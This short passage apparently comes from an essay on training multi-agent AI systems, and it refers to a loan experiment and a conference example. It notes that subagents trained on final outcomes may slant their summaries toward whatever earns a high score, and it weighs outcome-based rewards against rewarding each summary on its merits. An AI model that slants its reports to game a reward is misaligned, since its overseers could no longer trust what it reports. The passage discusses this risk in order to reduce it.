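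In the loan experiment, as in a divided agent system, one step writes a summary and the next decides from it. Training subagents on the final result gives them an incentive to include whatever the lead agent needs, such as the address of the riverside hotel, but also to slant their summaries towards whatever earns a high score. The risk of slanting is small for the conference, because anyone can add up the bill. When people can't judge the final result reliably, a developer may do better to reward each summary on its own merits and accept that the system will miss some good combinations.
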